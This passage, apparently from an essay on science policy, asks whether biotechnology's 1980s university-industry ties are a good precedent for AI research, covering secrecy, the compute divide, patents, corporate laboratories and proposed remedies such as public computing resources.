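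Dual affiliation is common again. Two of Work's interviewees were on loan from universities to companies. Another thought such arrangements might protect universities, because many of the famous people who seem to have left are still professors on leave. Akcigit and colleagues found that a growing share of AI academics' income comes from second jobs. They probably understate this share, because their records generally leave out consulting fees.

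Kenney objected to dual affiliation because he thought one person could not follow the rules of both business and the university. Taking leave from the university reduces that conflict during the leave, but the professor's students lose a teacher, and a professor who expects to go back to the company has a reason not to offend it.

Kenney also expected the public to lose its disinterested experts. In 2026, according to a story in Jewish World Review, Google and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, hired three leading economics professors from Stanford, Chicago and Virginia who study how AI affects jobs. They will produce research for decision-makers in government and business. Some observers worry that corporate backing can distort such work. The arrangement is more open than what Kenney described, because readers will know who employs these economists, whereas a professor's shareholdings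 were often hidden. But governments have little data on AI and jobs, and three of the people best able to provide it independently now work for companies with a stake in the findings.

### What the field studies

Industry's presence in AI research has been growing for a long time. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) found that 22 percent of papers at leading AI conferences had an industry co-author in 2000 and 38 percent in 2020. Miserocchi and colleagues, whose data run to 2023, put the share at over 45 percent.

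These figures count a paper as industry's if any of its authors works for a company, so they measure how often companies are involved, not how much of the work they do. Akcigit and colleagues found that industry's share of AI papers generally rose only from 27 to 32 percent over two decades. By the end of that period, industry employed more than two-thirds of the researchers and held 95 percent of the patents. In *Towards Industrial Convergence*, Houssard (2025) asked whether academics were adopting industry's practices and, like Kenney, began from Merton's four norms. In a sample of about 9,000 AI papers with published code, purely academic work was still the largest group and still differed from work with industry authors. But mixed teams of academics and company researchers chose questions and methods closer to industry's, and their papers and code were more successful, which gives ambitious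 academics a reason to join such teams.

Hoechst could influence research at Massachusetts General Hospital by declining to fund a project. In AI, a company can have a similar effect without paying anyone. One academic told Work that referees were objecting to papers without experiments on Atari video games, a test that Google's DeepMind laboratory had made popular. The academic thought these referees, who did not necessarily work for DeepMind, had come to believe that serious research needed big results on that kind of problem.

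Several studies suggest that the range of topics in AI research has narrowed. Houssard cites work by Klinger and by Frank showing that the research concentrates on a limited number of tasks and methods, especially when companies take part. Klinger and colleagues found that company researchers specialised in deep learning, which needs a lot of data and computing power, and worked less on other methods, on the social and ethical effects of AI, and on uses in fields such as health. Miserocchi and colleagues found a similar pattern in individual careers. After moving to the top firms, researchers produced more highly cited papers in AI but fewer in other areas of computer science.

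Funding is associated with a similar pattern. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that papers funded by Big Tech are cited more, but are also more insular and tend to cite recent work. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to evidence that industry has already affected what AI safety researchers choose to study.

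None of this proves that companies caused the narrowing. Deep learning worked far better than the older methods, so academics might have crowded into it anyway. The biotechnology surveys could not establish cause either.

It is also unclear whether research gets worse when it moves to a company. Jurowetzki and colleagues found that researchers' work tended to become less novel and less influential after they moved to industry. The evidence from comparing whole teams is mixed, and summaries of it differ. Miserocchi and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Liang and colleagues as finding more novelty in academic work and more citations for industry. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) summarises the same study as showing that industry's papers are more likely to be both disruptive and highly cited. Both descriptions could be right, since a paper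 can displace earlier work without being especially original.

Some of Work's interviewees also felt freer in industry. One said that corporate pressure influenced the direction of research less than the university's constant demand for papers and funding applications did. This supports Shapin's view that academic science was never as free as its defenders suppose. Others had found that a company's tolerance could end suddenly. One was returning to a university because their employer had turned to short-term work for clients. Another had lost their job when their company laid off a whole group of well-known researchers.

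### Secrecy

Secrecy was the best supported of Kenney's charges against biotechnology, and there are signs of it in AI. Akcigit and colleagues found that researchers who moved permanently from academia to industry published 65 percent fewer papers a year and obtained 530 percent more patents. The percentage increase in patents is so large because few of them had patented anything before. Their chance of patenting in a given year rose by only 6 percentage points.

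Miserocchi and colleagues compared researchers who joined the top technology firms with those who took tenure-track jobs. Five years later, the output of those who joined firms had fallen by about 57 percent relative to that of the tenure-track group. From this they estimate that about 1,050 AI papers and nearly 2,000 papers in other areas of computer science go unwritten or unpublished each year. They treat the estimate cautiously because researchers may publish more than usual just before they move, in the hope of an offer, which would exaggerate the later fall.

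Some people who join a company stop publishing because they now build products instead of doing research, not because their findings are secret. Ten years ago many AI companies were also fairly open. All of Work's interviewees in industry still considered it important to publish. Their employers let them do so partly to attract other researchers, who criticised Apple for publishing so little. Proximity to a good university had similarly helped biotechnology firms recruit.

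Companies have become more guarded about their results as those results have become more valuable. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying papers on generative AI for six months if it considered them strategic. Six months was also the threshold for a serious delay in Blumenthal's surveys of life scientists.

### What universities need from companies

In the early 1980s, chemical and drug companies needed universities' expertise, whereas university AI researchers now depend on companies for much of their equipment. One interviewee told Work in 2016 that some research was already possible only in industry, which had larger data sets and computing infrastructure than any university could build. This gap in computing power between company and academic researchers, called the compute divide, has given companies something to offer that Hoechst and Monsanto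 did not have.

In March 2025, for example, OpenAI announced that its NextGenAI programme would provide $50 million to 15 research institutions, including Harvard, MIT and Oxford. The support consists of research grants, money for computing, and API access to OpenAI's models.

The nominal sum is about the same as Hoechst's operating funds for Massachusetts General Hospital, but the dollar has lost more than two-thirds of its value since 1981, and OpenAI is dividing the money among 15 institutions, whereas Hoechst funded one department. An average of about $3 million each will not buy control of a university, but the form of the support matters more than the amount. Hoechst paid for a laboratory that the hospital owned and took a claim on licences in return. OpenAI is partly contributing access to its own product, so researchers who accept it learn to work with that product, and their experiments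 rely on a model that the company can change or withdraw.

Academics have other options, and a professor with several possible suppliers is in a much better position than a department with one sponsor. Companies have given away widely used tools, such as the programming libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow, and models that anyone can download and modify. Houssard also cites studies of other fields in which academics took the resources they needed from industrial partners and later reused the data for purely academic work.

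Universities can also offer companies their students. A researcher in industry told Work that universities competed for companies' attention to get funding for their students, and had become "almost like suppliers of grad students for companies". Another industry researcher was pleased to get three or four good interns from top universities every year. Kenney had worried that professors would steer students towards a company's problems. Pay in AI is high enough to give students reason to choose those problems themselves.

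## The case that biotechnology is a poor precedent for AI

Genentech had to run its first experiments in a university laboratory, and Kenney objected to the terms on which universities shared their resources with companies. An academic who needs a company's computers or models to do leading work is in a weaker position than Herbert Boyer, the professor who co-founded Genentech, and rules designed for someone like Boyer may not help.

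### The cost of a leading experiment

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 650 notable machine-learning models and defined a model as large-scale if the computing power used to train it was in the top quarter for its time. Academic laboratories built about 65 percent of the large-scale models in the early 2010s and about 10 percent a decade later. In 2022, teams made up entirely of company researchers built about 81 percent. The study excluded models that were notable only for wide use, because companies, unlike universities, have customers. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, which counted notable models of all sizes, put industry's share at nearly 90 percent for 2024.

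The gap was widest for models that learn from huge quantities of unlabelled data, such as language models. The largest such model that an academic team had led, the protein-sequence model ProtT5-XXL, used supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory but still took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for the largest company model.

Money explains only part of this. A large training run uses many processors, and it needs engineers who know how to divide the work among them and handle hardware failures. Few universities employ such engineers, and doctoral students usually work alone or in small teams. Many academics have instead turned to studying models that companies release. Google published its language model BERT in 2018, and the number of papers about BERT and its relatives at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021.

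This is the strongest argument against the biotechnology precedent, but it applies to building frontier models and not to all AI research. Many questions about AI need little computing power, and academics still work on a wider range of them than companies do. Government funding can also narrow the divide. Besiroglu and colleagues found that Chinese research organisations, with generous funding and computing power from government-sponsored laboratories, had built a notable share of the large models from outside industry. Universities in other countries lack computing power partly because their governments have not paid for it.

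### Two ratios that look comparable

In 1982 industry spent about 4 percent as much as the federal government on academic research. In AI, industry now seems to spend far more than the government. Borsato and Llerena (2024), in *The US university-industry link in the R&D of AI*, calculate that federal spending on AI research rose from about $600 million in 2018 to more than $1.8 billion in 2022, in 2022 dollars. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent $380 billion on AI in 2025, about 200 times the 2022 federal figure.

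But the two ratios measure different things. The 1982 ratio compares two sources of money for universities, while the AI ratio compares companies' spending on themselves, much of it on data centres that also serve customers, with a government research budget that only partly goes to universities.

Like-for-like comparisons are less dramatic. Kenney (2013), in *Commercialization or Engagement*, cites official statistics showing that companies had provided less than 10 percent of American university research funding in each of the previous thirty years. Even at MIT, their share had never passed 15 percent. The big change happened outside universities. According to Borsato and Llerena's figures for all research and development, industry spent an average of $48 billion a year between 1979 and 1988, and the federal government spent $44 billion. Between 2007 and 2020, the averages were $333 billion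 and $123 billion.

Kenney's book was about corporate money inside the university, and most corporate money in AI is spent outside it. The difference is real, but the statistics may exaggerate it. National averages hid how much industry was paying for molecular biology in the 1980s, and they could hide the same thing in computer science departments now.

### Companies own systems that do research

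Biotechnology startups courted professors because only a few people had mastered the techniques. A company with an AI system that can do research depends less on such experts, and Kenney's account describes nothing comparable.

AI systems now do some research work, such as writing code and running experiments, and the company that builds a system can use it before anyone else. This could widen the compute divide. Theorists traditionally needed little more than paper, so a shortage of computing power should have mattered least to them. But if the best way to attack an open problem is to run a model that only one company has, theorists outside that company are also at a disadvantage.

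Biotechnology companies sometimes controlled the tools of research. Kenney describes a cancer-prone mouse that Harvard researchers developed with federal money. Harvard patented it and licensed it exclusively to DuPont, which charged even university scientists a high price. But the mouse was useful in only one field, and scientists still had to design the experiments and interpret the results. An AI system that does some of that work in many fields gives its owner a much larger advantage.

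AI companies still need professors, or they would not pay so much to hire them. But a company that wanted a gene cloned in 1976 had to find a biologist who could do it, while an AI company with a hard problem can increasingly try its own model first.

### Patents count for less

Hoechst and Monsanto wanted licences to university discoveries. In what Kenney calls the biotechnology model, a university patents a discovery and licenses it to a large drug company or to a startup, often one the discoverer helped to found. Kenney cites his 1986 book as one of the earliest descriptions of this process, but complains that scholars and officials turned the story of one industry into a general rule. He writes that the model "profoundly misrepresents" what universities contribute to the economy when it is applied to the whole university.

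Kenney's main example from computing is the operating system Unix. A Berkeley professor heard its inventors, from AT&T's Bell Laboratories, describe it at a conference and asked for a copy. One of the inventors, who had a doctorate from Berkeley, returned to teach there for a year, and Berkeley students went to Bell as interns. With money from the Defense Department, Berkeley improved the program and gave its version to anyone who asked. Sun Microsystems built its workstations on a variant of it, and Apple later used it in its operating system. People and code moved in both directions between Bell and Berkeley, and Berkeley did not need a patent to spread its work.

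Kenney also cites a survey of 225 MIT engineering professors, some of whom estimated that patents accounted for only 7 percent of the technology that left their laboratories. Computing companies such as IBM and Intel have funded research on the condition that universities not patent the results. Kenney returned to the contrast between the biological sciences and information technology in a 2015 chapter written with Donald Patton. Its title, "One Size Does Not Fit Them All", is also their conclusion.

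Kenney himself has warned against extending the biotechnology precedent to computing, but the warning is narrow. The 2013 paper is about how knowledge gets from universities to companies, and in it Kenney explicitly declines to join the critics of "academic capitalism". It does not revisit the 1986 book's worries about secrecy and divided loyalties, which could arise in computing with or without patents.

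Large AI companies also collect many patents, and Borsato and Llerena treat this as one of the field's defining features, but owning patents doesn't mean depending on them. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues note in *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (2019) that patents protect knowledge better in the drug industry than in most others. A patent on a molecule stops competitors from selling it, but a competitor can often build a similar AI model without copying anything.

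AI companies can protect their work by keeping it secret. Besiroglu and colleagues examined 94 NeurIPS papers that presented new models. All-academic teams released their code about 81 percent of the time, and the estimated rate for all-industry teams was about 32 percentage points lower. The sample is small, but the finding fits the drop in publication among researchers who move to companies. Reforming the Bayh-Dole Act, as Kenney and Patton proposed, would therefore change little in AI. Kenney's fear of secrecy applies more strongly to AI than to biotechnology, because a patent at least requires its owner to publish the invention.

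### Bell Laboratories and the prewar university

If biotechnology is the wrong precedent, the large corporate laboratory is an obvious alternative. Arora and colleagues trace its rise and fall. In the late nineteenth century, American companies mostly bought inventions from outsiders. General Electric founded a research laboratory in 1900, and others followed, partly because antitrust enforcement made it harder to grow by buying competitors. In the late 1960s, Bell Laboratories employed 15,000 people, about 1,200 of whom had doctorates. In the 1960s, DuPont's central laboratory published more in the leading American chemistry journal than MIT and Caltech combined.

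From the 1980s, many companies cut back their laboratories and looked to universities and startups for ideas. Biotechnology developed in this period. Universities did the research, small firms turned it into inventions, and large firms developed and sold the products. Arora and colleagues present AI as a case where large companies still had advantages in doing their own research. In 2018 Google employed more than 1,700 AI researchers. It had a private collection of 300 million labelled images, compared with about a million in the best-known public collection from a university, and its engineers designed chips for the work. Between 2011 and 2018, large companies published 12 percent of the papers at five leading AI conferences but 32 percent of those later cited in patents.

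This precedent leads to a more optimistic view of industry's role. Bell Laboratories produced the transistor, and other companies made fortunes from ideas that Xerox developed at its Palo Alto laboratory but failed to exploit. On this view, the public should worry less about companies doing science than about companies keeping their science secret or giving it up, as DuPont did when it closed its central laboratory in 2016.

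AI does not fit this history perfectly either. Arora and colleagues doubted that startups could match Google's research, yet OpenAI and Anthropic now compete with Google to build the best models, using money and computing power from Microsoft, Amazon and Google itself. Kenney found that small biotechnology firms also ended up depending on large ones.

Borsato and Llerena argue that American research before the Second World War resembled today's. In both periods, large companies did most of the industrial research, hired many of the new PhDs and accumulated patents, while public money for universities was limited and came from scattered sources. Before the war, companies also paid for fellowships and sometimes advised universities on what to study. Borsato and Llerena conclude that close ties with industry are normal, and that the period from 1945 to the 1980s, when governments funded science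 without expecting quick returns, was the exception. They see no threat to universities' autonomy. Because they treat biotechnology as a recent instance of the same long pattern, their argument weakens the case for seeing biotechnology as a special warning, but it doesn't show that AI is different.

Their historical account is more convincing than their reassurance. They say they have no evidence against the charge that industry is narrowing AI research, and Arora and colleagues describe the prewar years as much less harmonious. DuPont hired Wallace Carothers, who later invented nylon, away from Harvard by offering better equipment and more time for research, much as AI companies recruit now. MIT pursued industrial contracts aggressively. The chemist G. N. Lewis left MIT for Berkeley and complained of "industrial intrusions into university research", and Arthur Noyes, a former acting president,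 left for Caltech after a dispute over the same issue. MIT later shut down individual industrial research programmes, and Caltech refused direct consulting for companies. Universities kept their autonomy partly by resisting industry, which they could afford to do after the war because they had federal money.

Writing in 2024, Borsato and Llerena also thought that universities were settling into a new role in AI, training scientists in fundamentals and leaving most technical development to companies. If AI systems take over more of the tasks that companies give to new researchers, universities may lose some of their value as suppliers of staff too.

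### Different problems, different remedies

Kenney's precedent suggests university rules as a remedy, because the problem he described was professors with two sets of duties. Universities can require professors to disclose shareholdings, limit their outside work, or bar them from profiting from sponsored research, as Washington University did. Such rules would suit an AI professor with a second job at a company, but they wouldn't help one who has no company ties and no computing power.

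Besiroglu and colleagues recommend national computing facilities for academic researchers, such as the US National AI Research Resource, a federal programme that provides computing power, data and models. They would give priority to work that companies have little reason to do, including research on how large models work and fail, and models for neglected diseases or languages with little training data.

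The National AI Research Resource could support a great deal of academic research, but it is too small to put universities level with the companies at the frontier. In 2023, the federal task force that designed it proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years, or about $430 million a year. Four companies spent nearly 900 times that annual amount on AI in 2025. The National Science Foundation opened a pilot version in January 2024 with ten other federal agencies and 25 outside partners, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI.

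The history of corporate laboratories points to antitrust policy. A 1956 legal settlement forced AT&T to license all 7,820 of its existing patents to American companies without charge. According to a study that Arora and colleagues cite, later inventions building on those patents increased by 14 percent, mostly because of young and small companies. There was no significant increase in telecommunications, where AT&T could still shut out competitors by other means. Since patents are not the main barrier in AI either, a similar order would probably have to provide access to computing power or the models themselves.

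Defenders of the biotechnology precedent can reply that conflict-of-interest rules would still be needed even with public compute. The pilot relies partly on company contributions, so an academic may need a company's goodwill to study that company's model. Besiroglu and colleagues also propose structured access, in which a developer lets outsiders examine a model under controlled conditions, but this too may depend on the developer's goodwill. They recommend independent audits as well, but whoever pays the auditors could influence them.

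Having enough computing power does not make a researcher independent. Besiroglu and colleagues mention a well-known 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, written partly by Google employees, one of whom reportedly lost their job because of it.
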